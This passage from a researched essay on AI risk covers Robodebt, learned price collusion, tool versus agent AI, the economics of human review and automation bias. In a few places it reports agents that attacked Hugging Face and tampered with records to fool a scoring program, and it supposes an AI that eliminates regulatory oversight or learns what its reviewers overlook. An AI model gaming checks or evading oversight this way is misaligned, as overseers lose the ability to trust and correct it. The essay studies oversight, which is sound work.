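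The same history also supports the agency view, because journalists, lawyers and courts eventually stopped the scheme, and the government cancelled the debts and refunded the money. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the Federal Court approved a further $475 million in compensation in June 2026. People could stop the scheme partly because the mistake was simple enough to state in a sentence and compare with the law. If a trained model had estimated the debts from hundreds of variables, critics might have had trouble saying what was wrong with it. The Royal Commission similarly warned that future programmes using AI could do more damage because of their speed and scale, and because their failures would be hard to trace.

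### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Robodebt followed a fixed rule, but other systems search for whatever raises a chosen number and may find methods their owners never considered. Economists have studied this in pricing programs, starting from an influential 2020 simulation by Calvano and colleagues.

Two simulated firms sell similar products, and a separate program sets each firm's price. In every round each program picks one of 15 prices. It keeps a table with a row for every pair of prices that the two firms could have charged in the previous round (15 × 15 = 225 rows) and a column for each price it could charge next. Each cell holds an estimate of the long-run profit from making that choice in that situation. After each round the program updates the cell it used:

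new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit just earned + 0.95 × best estimate in the next row)

At first the programs try many prices at random, and over time they settle on whichever has the highest estimate. This method is called Q-learning. The programs can't communicate, and the tables contain nothing about customers, fairness or competition law.

Ordinary competition would lead to a price of about 1.47 in this market, and a monopolist would charge about 1.93. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs and found an average price of about 1.78, two-thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

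Calvano and colleagues believed the programs kept prices high by punishing price cuts, as a cartel punishes a member that cheats. When they forced one program to undercut its rival for a round, the rival cut its own price, and then both returned to the old level. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same pattern, but their other results don't fit this explanation. A forced price increase, which a cartel would welcome, usually provoked the same reaction as a cut. In nine pairs out of ten, prices returned to the same level after any disturbance. And a program that deviated in the best possible way, over more than one round, would have gained 17.5% on average, so deviating was profitable despite the supposed punishment, and the programs simply hadn't learned to do it.

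*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that much simpler pricing systems, which learn less, can produce high prices without threats or punishments.

It is less certain how much of this happens in real shops. Calvano's programs needed about a million rounds to settle, which would take 114 years at one price change an hour. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced algorithms can sometimes learn to collude much faster. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites some real-world evidence from research by Assad and colleagues on German petrol stations. Where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one did. This fits the simulations, but it doesn't show what the software had learned.

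In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) studied the same question in financial markets. In their simulation, several Q-learning programs are given an asset's true value and trade on it. When one program trades aggressively, it moves the price towards the true value, which leaves less profit for all of them. The programs therefore earn more as a group if they all trade less aggressively.

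The programs learned to do so in two ways. Where there was little random trading by others, they held back until the price strayed far from its usual level, then traded aggressively for a while, which made it costly for any program to stop holding back early. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial intelligence". Where there was a lot of random trading, the programs learned no such strategy but still made excess profits, through what the economists call "artificial stupidity". Aggressive strategies have volatile results. A program drops one after an unlucky heavy loss, so its low estimate of that strategy is never corrected. After a lucky win it keeps using the strategy, which gradually corrects the estimate, and it may still drop the strategy after a later loss. Mostly cautious strategies survive, and because every program is cautious, they all profit at other traders'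 expense.

In both cases the market became less liquid and prices carried less information. Dou and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept, and they gave every program the same algorithm and settings, which makes this kind of coordination easier. The doubts about punishment in the pricing experiments are also a reason to be cautious about the first mechanism, though nobody has shown that they apply to the trading model.

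Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and that Dou and colleagues themselves say there was no agreement, communication or intent. This is a fair point about the word, and it matters to any law that prohibits agreements, but the other traders lose the same amount whether or not the behavior is called collusion.

### Are these programs agents?

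The pricing programs are agents to a slight degree by Bengio and colleagues' definition. They are goal-directed, because they favour higher profits over lower ones. Their only affordance is naming a price, and their intelligence amounts to a table of 3,375 numbers. They don't plan in Carlsmith's sense, because they have no model of the world to predict what a plan would do. They also couldn't represent being switched off, so they couldn't try to prevent it.

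So unlike Robodebt, they are not a clean example of harm without goals, though they have no strategy against people. The individual program may also be the wrong thing to examine. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso took programs that had trained in different pairs, stopped them from learning further and matched them with programs they hadn't trained with. Their prices fell most of the way back to the competitive level. The high prices depended on the pair, so a regulator who tested each program separately could find nothing wrong with either.

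Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) goes further and argues that an AI that does exactly what people ask may be more dangerous than one that rebels. In one of its examples, an AI told to maximise a company's profits decides to eliminate regulatory oversight. To do that, the AI would have to model the regulators, identify them as an obstacle and plan around them, which would make it the power-seeking agent described in the previous section. The danger comes from its planning rather than its obedience, since the pricing programs also follow instructions and the harm they do is limited to overcharging people.

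### How much damage each route could do

So far, the damage from learned pricing has been mostly financial and spread over many customers. It could seriously harm someone who can't afford the higher price of something essential, but nothing in these experiments suggests a mass catastrophe. Crashes caused by the speed of trading are a different problem.

Repeated error has already caused serious harm, in Robodebt. It could cause a mass catastrophe if the faulty system controlled something that millions of people need to stay alive. A false warning to people with nuclear weapons could also cause one, as nearly happened in 1980. It is much harder to see how repeated error could cause an existential catastrophe. A fixed rule doesn't adapt when people try to remove it, and officials who protect it can lose their jobs, an election or a court case. The error would have to kill everyone before anyone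 could correct it, or people would have to lose the ability to correct it.

Misuse could cause the most harm. A mass catastrophe is plausible if a tool AI gives a capable group the help it lacks, although the trial suggests that mid-2025 models did not help beginners much. Evidence that AI could cause enormous harm is not enough to show that it could cause extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that people live in many places and circumstances, so an argument for extinction must explain why no group would survive or adapt.

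A person who used AI to take power permanently could cause an existential catastrophe without killing everyone. That person would be the intelligent adversary that, on the agency view, such a catastrophe requires. But for the regime to be permanent, loyal successors or machines would have to keep enforcing it after the ruler died. Successors can quarrel or change their minds. Machines that could hold power for centuries against people trying to take it back would need to plan and adapt, which would make them agents.

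## Why do tools get turned into agents?

If the worst outcomes require an AI that plans, developers might avoid them by building only tools. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in 2012 in a critique of the Singularity Institute, which was trying to work out how to give a superintelligent AI safe goals. His model for a safer AI was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then shows the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can ignore it or change the settings, and the program has no reason to trick them.

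In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern quotes Karnofsky's case for tool AI. Karnofsky argued that most software first calculates which action would score highest on some measure. A tool then displays that action, along with the alternatives and their likely effects, whereas an agent carries it out. As long as programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it, they can build the tool version. Karnofsky thought such a tool could be extremely useful and much safer than an agent.

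Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied that displaying the result is harder than it sounds. A driver can judge a route at a glance because they care about little besides time and distance. A plan for curing a disease could have thousands of steps and affect many things people value. Nobody could check all of it, and the program would need a model of what people care about to select which effects to mention. Gwern cites a similar worry from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, that a summary might omit a plan's most important drawback or present the plan in the most attractive light.

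Displaying an answer can also affect the world. Suppose developers reward a program for accurate forecasts, and many bank customers read them. A forecast that a bank will fail could cause a run on the bank, which would make the forecast accurate. A program that took this into account when choosing its forecasts would be an agent, even though it could only publish text. This problem doesn't arise with tools that ignore the effects of their own answers.

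*Tools want to become agents*, a short essay on an internet forum, adds that a tool might recommend being turned into an agent, even if it doesn't want anything. To find the most efficient plan, it has to consider everything its owner could use, including itself. For almost any goal, the best plan might be to let the tool do the work. One commenter objected that a tool instructed to do one thing and stop would stop. That's true, but before stopping it could suggest that the owner connect it to the company's accounts, and the owner might agree because that really was the most efficient plan.

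### The cost of waiting for a person

Gwern gives two reasons why agents will replace tools, and the first is economic. Customers want results more than advice. For example, someone who asks for directions would usually rather be driven there.

A person who approves each step also limits how fast the whole process can go. Suppose a machine takes five seconds to prepare an action and a person takes another five to approve it. Removing the person makes the process twice as fast. If engineers cut the machine's part to 0.05 seconds, an action with approval still takes 5.05 seconds, so removing the person makes the process about a hundred times as fast. This follows from Amdahl's law, a rule in computing that the part of a process that isn't sped up limits the gain from speeding up the rest. As the machine gets faster, removing the reviewer therefore speeds up the process by a larger factor, even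 if the reviewer works as quickly as before.

The human reviewer may also become less useful. Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, the program did most of the playing, and people chose among its suggestions. From about 2007, players increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now mostly prepare the openings. Chess is an easy case for this argument because each game's result shows who played better and a bad move hurts nobody else. Gwern accepts that laws, unusual situations and the fear of rare disasters could slow the same change elsewhere.

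The economic prediction has held up well, at least in software, where developers now routinely sell their best models as agents.

### Learning by acting

Gwern's second reason, which would apply even if nobody minded waiting for approval, is that a system can learn more from the same amount of data if it chooses what to examine. Suppose a model has to find the temperature, between 0 and 100 degrees, above which a component fails. If the tests are at random temperatures, it will need roughly a hundred or more to narrow the answer to about one degree. If it chooses the temperatures, it can do this in seven tests by starting at 50, going on to 25 or 75 depending on the result, and continuing to halve the range.

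An AI can similarly choose to use more computing time on the hard parts of a problem. It can also search for better versions of its own design. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from the rewards. It played against itself, which let it explore positions that no human game contained. Gwern adds that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, because it can choose to only answer questions. This assumes that the agent has learned when to hold back.

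But much of this "agency" is harmless. A model that chooses which temperature to test isn't gaining influence over anyone, and AlphaGo, for example, could only place stones on a board. A company could also train a model this way and then let it do nothing but answer questions. The argument bears on loss of control only if the most useful lessons come from acting among real people, money and computers. That may be true of running a business, but it is much less obvious for mathematics.

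### Bounded services and trained predictors

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler described how advanced AI could instead consist of many services, each of which does a bounded task with limited resources and then stops. A drug company might use one service to search the literature, another to design molecules and a third to plan trials. Together they could do what a general agent does, though none would have a lasting goal of its own. Drexler accepted that agency has benefits but, in Gwern's summary, expected narrow tools to outcompete agents economically.

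So far, the prediction that AI systems would be narrow has held up poorly. Companies use the same general model to write programs, analyse data and draft documents. The prediction that their tasks would be bounded has held up better, since people mostly give agents one job at a time. But an agent with a bounded job can still be dangerous, as when agents whose only task was to pass a test attacked Hugging Face.

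The computer scientist Boaz Barak disputes Gwern's second argument because he has a different view of where intelligence comes from. He thinks the best way to turn computing power into intelligence is to train a model to predict a fixed collection of data. By his account, 99.9% of the computing for GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, went into this kind of training, and a light addition made the model useful in conversation. Barak accepts that companies will build useful agents, and he doesn't claim that people must always approve what those agents do.

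Developers still begin with a large predictor, as Barak expected, but what they add to it now matters much more. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Reinforcement learning is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. So Gwern was right that learning by acting would add a lot, at least where the system can quickly find out whether it succeeded.

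Even if Barak is right about intelligence, that would not stop companies from turning AI tools into agents. If nearly all the cost goes into the predictor, a company that owns one can make it an agent for little extra money. A policy of building only tools would then depend on every owner of a powerful predictor refusing to do this, even though it would be profitable.

### When does it pay to stop reviewing?

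An example with invented numbers shows how an operator might make this decision. Suppose a firm uses an AI agent to update its clients' websites and pays an employee $2 to review each update. One update in 1,000 is wrong, and each wrong update costs the firm $1,000, so without review, errors would cost an average of $1 per update. The reviewer catches 80% of the errors, which saves $0.80 per update. That is less than the $2 review fee, so the firm drops the review and saves a net $1.20 per update.

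Now suppose each error also exposes the data of people who visit the site, costing them $5,000. Review then saves 80% of $6, or $4.80 per update, and still costs $2. Review should stay, but the firm will still drop it unless it has to pay for the visitors' losses or cares about them for another reason.

In general, review is worth its cost when

error rate × share of errors caught × loss per error > cost of review

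Review therefore saves the firm money only if more than one update in 400 is wrong. When the visitors' losses are included, review is worth its cost if more than one in 2,400 is wrong. As the AI improves, its error rate will fall below the first threshold well before the second. In between, the firm has good reason to stop checking, although the checks are still worth more than they cost when visitors are counted. Once the error rate is below the second threshold, dropping the review is reasonable for everyone, at least on these numbers.

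Competition can make a firm drop review that saves more than it costs. Suppose each error costs the firm $3,000. Reviewing an update then costs $2 and prevents $2.40 in errors on average, so a firm without rivals would keep doing it. But review takes time, and if only one of two firms drops it, that firm becomes faster and takes business worth $1 per update from the other. The table shows what each update costs a firm in review, errors and lost business, minus any business it gains.

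| | Rival reviews | Rival doesn't review |
|---|---|---|
| Firm reviews | $2.60 | $3.60 |
| Firm doesn't review | $2.00 | $3.00 |

Whatever the rival does, the firm saves $0.60 by dropping the review. The rival reasons the same way, so both drop it and each pays $3.00 instead of the $2.60 it would have paid if both had kept it. The visitors' average loss rises even more, from $1 to $5 per update. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither firm can solve it alone, but an agreement or a law that made both keep the review would leave both better off.

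These calculations depend on the error rate, and much of what the firm knows about it comes from reviewing. If the firm stops reviewing, it may not notice when a new version of the AI or a new kind of client makes errors more common. The calculations also assume that reviewers catch 80% of errors, but reviewers who have seen hundreds of correct updates may catch far fewer.

Second, a firm can review only some updates. Using the original numbers, if the firm can identify the tenth of updates that contains nine tenths of the errors, reviewing only those costs an average of $0.20 per update and saves $0.72, so the firm gains even if it ignores the visitors. Whether real operators replace full review with selective review like this or stop reviewing is an empirical question.

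### What programmers hand over

Most of the evidence comes from programming, where people first used agents on a large scale. For its February 2026 study, Anthropic analysed millions of interactions in Claude Code and in products that other companies build on its models. In Claude Code, it could measure how long the agent worked before finishing, asking a question or being interrupted. In other companies' products, it could see only individual actions, so it had Claude estimate the risk and autonomy of nearly a million of them.

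The median run in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest runs were quickly getting longer. In October 2025, one run in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes. By January 2026 that threshold had risen to over 45 minutes, though it then fell somewhat. The increase was steady and did not jump when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that better models were not the only cause, and that people were also trusting the agent more and giving it more ambitious work.

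Experienced users relied more on automatic approval, as the cost argument predicts, but they also interrupted the agent more often than beginners did. This suggests that they had not simply stopped supervising it. If they step in mainly when something goes wrong, as Anthropic believes, their approach is close to the selective review that was worthwhile in the example.

Other explanations are less reassuring. Someone who approves every action has little need to interrupt, so we can learn little from beginners' low rate about how closely they watch. Experienced users may also be attempting harder tasks, which go wrong more often. And the number of interruptions doesn't measure how many errors the users missed.

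Human involvement also fell as the work became more complex. In other companies' products, people had some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. One reason is that complex tasks have too many steps for a person to approve each. In Claude Code, Claude partly made up for this by stopping to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions help, but people who rely on them may never see the decisions the agent wrongly treats as safe.

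Most of these actions were not dangerous. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, and about 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. The 73% figure is probably too high, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic concludes that requiring people to approve every action would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion, although the arithmetic of selective review gives the conclusion some support. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can test the result before they use it. A lawyer or doctor, by contrast, may have to redo most of the work to check an agent's answer.

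A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), looked at which decisions people kept for themselves in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and classified each as the user's or Claude's. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do the work. Each instruction usually led to about ten actions, but sometimes to more than a hundred.

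People who knew more about the task delegated more. Claude took about five actions per instruction from a novice and about twelve per instruction from an expert. By Anthropic's strictest measure of success, which required evidence such as passing tests, novices succeeded in 15% of sessions and people with at least intermediate knowledge in 28–33%. So the people who delegated the most were also relatively well placed to notice mistakes. This is encouraging, but it may not last if people who start out with agents never acquire that knowledge. The study also excluded sessions that run without a user present, which make up a substantial share of Claude Code's activity and probably have the weakest supervision.

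### How much could people hand over?

METR estimates what agents could do without help using a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers METR could check.

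A model with a 27-hour time horizon still fails half of the tasks of that length, so an employer would take a large risk by not checking its work. METR also tested work that requires more judgement. According to Newsroom America, it asked models to design new ways of evaluating AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. These results suggest that employers will be able to delegate well-defined work long before they can safely let models choose what to work on.

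AI companies have the strongest reasons to delegate, because they compete with each other and understand the technology best. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that by November the agents were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, but still failed 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

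Google DeepMind's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), similarly found no significant overall acceleration of AI research, and found that humans remained involved even where AI had automated parts of the work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. This illustrates the difference between doing work and controlling it. However, the 88% figure doesn't show how carefully people checked the code, and a brief correction may count the same as an hour of joint work.

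The gains from using agents to improve AI may already be large. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure them with unusual access to the company. Its main finding, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that progress was roughly twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the increase was probably due to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check this. In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, also said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in his company's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His claim is hard to reconcile with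 the October report unless the effect grew quickly or he used a looser standard.

If agents do speed up AI research this much, a company that limited itself to tools would fall behind in building the next model as well as in selling the current one, which is the strongest form of Gwern's prediction. For now, AI companies choose their own research directions, partly because models are bad at choosing them. If models become better at this than the researchers, companies will face the same trade-off over research directions that the firm faced over its website updates.

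## Does a human who approves each decision keep control?

The firm that paid an employee $2 to review each website update relied on that person to catch 80% of the errors. If the reviewer catches far fewer, a human still approves each update, but the approval has become a formality. Engineers ran into this problem in factories and aircraft cockpits long before modern AI.

### Bainbridge's ironies

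In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge considered what happens to the operators of an industrial plant after engineers automate it. Engineers who think people are unreliable automate everything they can. The operators keep the tasks the engineers couldn't automate, and also have to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that people are bad at this job and that automation makes them worse at it.

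Watching an automated system is hard because almost nothing happens. Even a highly motivated person can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display that rarely changes. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Taking over from a machine is hard, partly because skills fade without use. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new output level smoothly, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. After a long spell of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a novice, and will probably have to step in just when something unusual has gone wrong. The operator also has to know what state the plant is in. People who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it,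 which is impossible in an emergency. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which later generations would not have.

Someone who approves every decision has to act each time, unlike someone watching dials, but clicking "approve" can become as automatic as copying numbers into a log. Even a fully attentive operator has a problem if the owners installed the computer because its judgement is better than the operator's. The operator must then know when to overrule it, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

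### How often people accept a machine's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have led people to reject it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for it among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

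People who knew least about AI changed their answer after an estimated 19% of the AI's recommendations. The rate was 29% among people with some familiarity and 22% among the most familiar. Knowing a little about AI seems to make people trust it more, though they become somewhat warier as they learn more. Some of the advice was right, so changing an answer wasn't always a mistake.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier pictures, where participants could check the advice, the public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of all trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Counting only the trials where the advice was wrong, the rates were roughly 18% and 8%.

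Training may explain the difference, which would be good news for armies that have officers approve targets, but Kahn and colleagues can't show that it does. The cadets were volunteers who took the test three years after the public did, and they were better at the task to begin with, although the researchers adjusted for their practice scores.

People can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues counted this in about 45% of trials in both groups. That figure is probably too high, because they counted people who kept their first answer as rejecting the advice, and the number of trials suggests that this included people whose first answer was right.

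Professionals make these mistakes too, even on routine work. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10 and asked what grade it deserved. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so the fair grade was easy to work out. It was 8 for some teachers, making the 5 too harsh, and 2 for others, making it too lenient. The researchers told some teachers, chosen at random, that a colleague had given the 5, and told the rest that an AI had.

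A teacher who accepted the harsh grade unchanged would have been 3 points from the fair one. Teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh grade ended up about 1.4 points away on average, and the AI label added another 0.3 points, or 22%. When the grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. "When it's being strict, people read that as competence," Megalokonomou said in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. The effect was clear only among younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, though it is uncertain whether these groups really differ from the others.

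The 1.4 points may matter more than the 0.3, because teachers who could see which answers were right still left much of a colleague's mistake in place. A large part of the problem seems to be that people stay close to the first grade they see. Real marking is harder, because nobody supplies a list of the correct answers. But no real student's grade depended on the experiment, so the teachers had less reason to be careful.

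### Do people lose the skill to work alone?

Some of the best evidence on this comes from endoscopists, doctors who use a camera to look for growths in the bowel. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI to help detect growths. The doctors then used it for some patients and not for others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after, 1,443 in total. The share in which doctors found an adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) or a cancer fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 examinations each.

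The comparison wasn't randomised, so the patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. The later group is known to have included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, which makes the fall more striking. But the doctors found no fewer cancers or advanced adenomas than before. Zhou also points out that the study doesn't report how long the doctors spent looking, which can affect how much they find.

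Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss and no lasting improvement in skill. They followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of examinations before, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% afterwards. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the first and last figures were about the same. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed.

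Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI with other patients, so they may have got used to it pointing things out, whereas the Norwegians had gone back to working without it. If that explains the difference, the loss wears off. But some of the less experienced Norwegians did very few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in the Polish study. The doctors in both studies had all learned to do examinations without AI, so neither tests what happens to people who never work without it.

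### Time and authority

Even a skilled and alert reviewer needs enough time to check each decision and the authority to refuse it. Someone who has to review 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. Refusing often takes longer than approving, because the reviewer has to justify the refusal and find an alternative. So a reviewer who is behind schedule has a reason to approve.

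In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a hypothetical hospital where doctors review treatment plans written by an AI called DocBot. Doctors who have no authority to change the plans can't improve them, but their approval may still make patients trust the plans more. A powerless reviewer can therefore do more harm than an openly automatic system. Robodebt's staff, whose warnings never reached the minister's briefings, were similarly powerless.

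### When a reviewer adds errors

The earlier calculation about website updates also assumed that the reviewer never rejects a good update. Suppose instead that an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. A reviewer catches 8 of these but also overturns 1% of the 980 correct ones, or about 10. With the 12 errors the reviewer missed, that makes about 22 errors, compared with 20 if there had been no reviewer.

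In general, a reviewer reduces the number of errors only if

error rate × share of errors caught > (1 − error rate) × share of correct recommendations overturned

Here the reviewer corrects 0.8% of all decisions (0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008) but wrongly overturns 0.98% (0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098). To break even, the reviewer would have to catch 49% of the machine's errors instead of 40%. The same reviewer would do more harm with a more accurate machine, but would be very useful with a less accurate one.

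| Wrong recommendations per 1,000 | Errors caught (40%) | Correct ones overturned (1%) | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 9 | 69 |
| 20 | 8 | about 10 | about 22 |
| 5 | 2 | about 10 | about 13 |

The last row may even be too generous to the reviewer, because someone who sees only five errors in 1,000 cases will probably stop looking for them. But the table treats all errors as equally bad. If missing a tumour is ten times as bad as ordering an unnecessary scan, a reviewer who catches 8 tumours and orders 10 unnecessary scans is well worth having.

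In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* summarises research on medical diagnosis, baggage screening and face matching in which the AI was more accurate than people. People generally did better with the AI's help than without it, but worse than the AI alone. The people wanted to contribute something, and they underestimated how good the AI was.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although the same misleading shadow on a scan could fool both. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can overcome these mistakes, it is best to give most cases to either a person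 or an AI alone, rather than to a person with an AI's help. People can still contribute, because radiologists did perform better when they had background information that the AI may lack.

People trust machines too much in some experiments and too little in others. In both cases, the reviewer has to tell the machine's wrong answers from its right ones, and changing how much they trust it overall doesn't help with that. A reviewer who trusts the machine less will miss fewer of its errors but overturn more of its correct answers, and more trust has the opposite effect.

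### What makes oversight work?

The simplest remedy is a warning. In three experiments, Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked people to diagnose a fictitious disease from images of tissue. Most participants classified 60 images with help from an AI that kept making the same kind of mistake, then 25 without it. Those told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer of its mistakes, and were less likely to repeat them when working alone, than those told that it was right 80% of the time. A general warning about AI errors and bias also helped. But people who received the warning and used the AI still made more errors than people who never had the AI. Warnings are therefore worth giving but not enough. The EU's AI Act asks for little more, requiring only that overseers can stay aware of automation bias, as Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note in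 *Automation Bias in the AI Act*.

A more promising approach is to have reviewers judge each case themselves before they see the machine's answer. A teacher who had already graded the exercise would have had less reason to stay close to the 5. In the aircraft experiments, everyone answered first, and most people kept their answer when the AI's advice was wrong. But no comparison group saw the advice first, so it is unclear how much the order helped.

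Having the person do the whole job again uses up most of the savings from automation. A firm could do this for a random sample instead, perhaps one case in twenty. That would also show how often the machine is wrong and keep the reviewers in practice. Bainbridge similarly suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short time each shift or, if that isn't possible, practise on a simulator.

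Reviewers also need to find out when they were wrong, including when they overturned a correct answer. People who run a process by hand often see the result within seconds and can correct themselves. Someone who approves loans may not learn for years which approvals were mistakes, and may never be told.

Feedback doesn't always work, however. DHInsights reported on experiments in which an AI classified fictitious patients as more or less sensitive to a treatment, though they were all the same. Doctors treated a series of these patients and saw who recovered, but still believed the classification. In a second experiment the treatment did nothing, and the doctors didn't notice that either. They did no better than laypeople had in an earlier study. Reviewers may need someone to collect the results and point out the pattern.

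Giving reviewers enough time may mean slowing the machine down. Bainbridge argued that if people have to check a computer's decisions, the computer must make them by methods and at a rate that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. An agent that makes a hundred changes and then asks for approval of them all doesn't meet this requirement. An AI could also save reviewers time by sending them only the cases it is unsure about, as In-Mind suggests, but this has the same weakness as relying on Claude Code's questions.

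A reviewer must also be able to say no, which requires formal authority, managers who don't punish people for delays, and another way to get the work done. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched it to manual. Those operators could refuse the automation and still knew how to run the plant.

### Why not remove the reviewer?

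If reviewers often add errors, it is reasonable to do without them where the AI is clearly more accurate, mistakes are easy to undo and everyone agrees on what counts as a mistake. A reviewer who makes the results worse and is there only to reassure people should be removed.

But even a perfectly accurate system can be given the wrong aim. Suppose a hospital tells an AI to give beds to the patients who will recover fastest. The AI does this almost perfectly, so by the arithmetic above a reviewer would only add errors. Counting errors wouldn't reveal that the hospital is turning away its sickest patients, because those recommendations are correct by the standard the hospital chose. Robodebt's measures of success likewise couldn't show that its method was unlawful.

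Someone who approves one case at a time may not notice this either, since each decision can look sensible. The hospital needs people who review results across many patients, hear from patients it turned away, and have the power to suspend the system and change its aim. With such people in place, the hospital could keep control without approving individual decisions, but if it relied only on a doctor signing each one, it could have very little control.

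The error counts also come from systems that weren't trying to get their mistakes approved. An AI agent with its own goal might learn what its reviewer tends to overlook. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tampered with records to fool a scoring program, but none of these experiments tested how well a human reviewer would catch such tampering. A low error rate in routine work is therefore a weak reason to stop supervising an agent.

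Removing reviewers also makes it harder to keep people who can correct the system's aim. If doctors stop allocating beds, eventually none of them will know from experience what a good allocation looks like, or be able to take over if the hospital switches the system off. The hospital could prevent this by having some doctors keep making these decisions themselves. But this would cost money every year, and as long as the AI worked well, it would look like a waste.

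## What happens when machines decide faster than people can react?

A reviewer can correct a machine's decision before it takes effect only if the machine pauses for approval. Many machines don't, because people use them for their speed. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that people could lose control of such machines even if the machines were no more intelligent than people.

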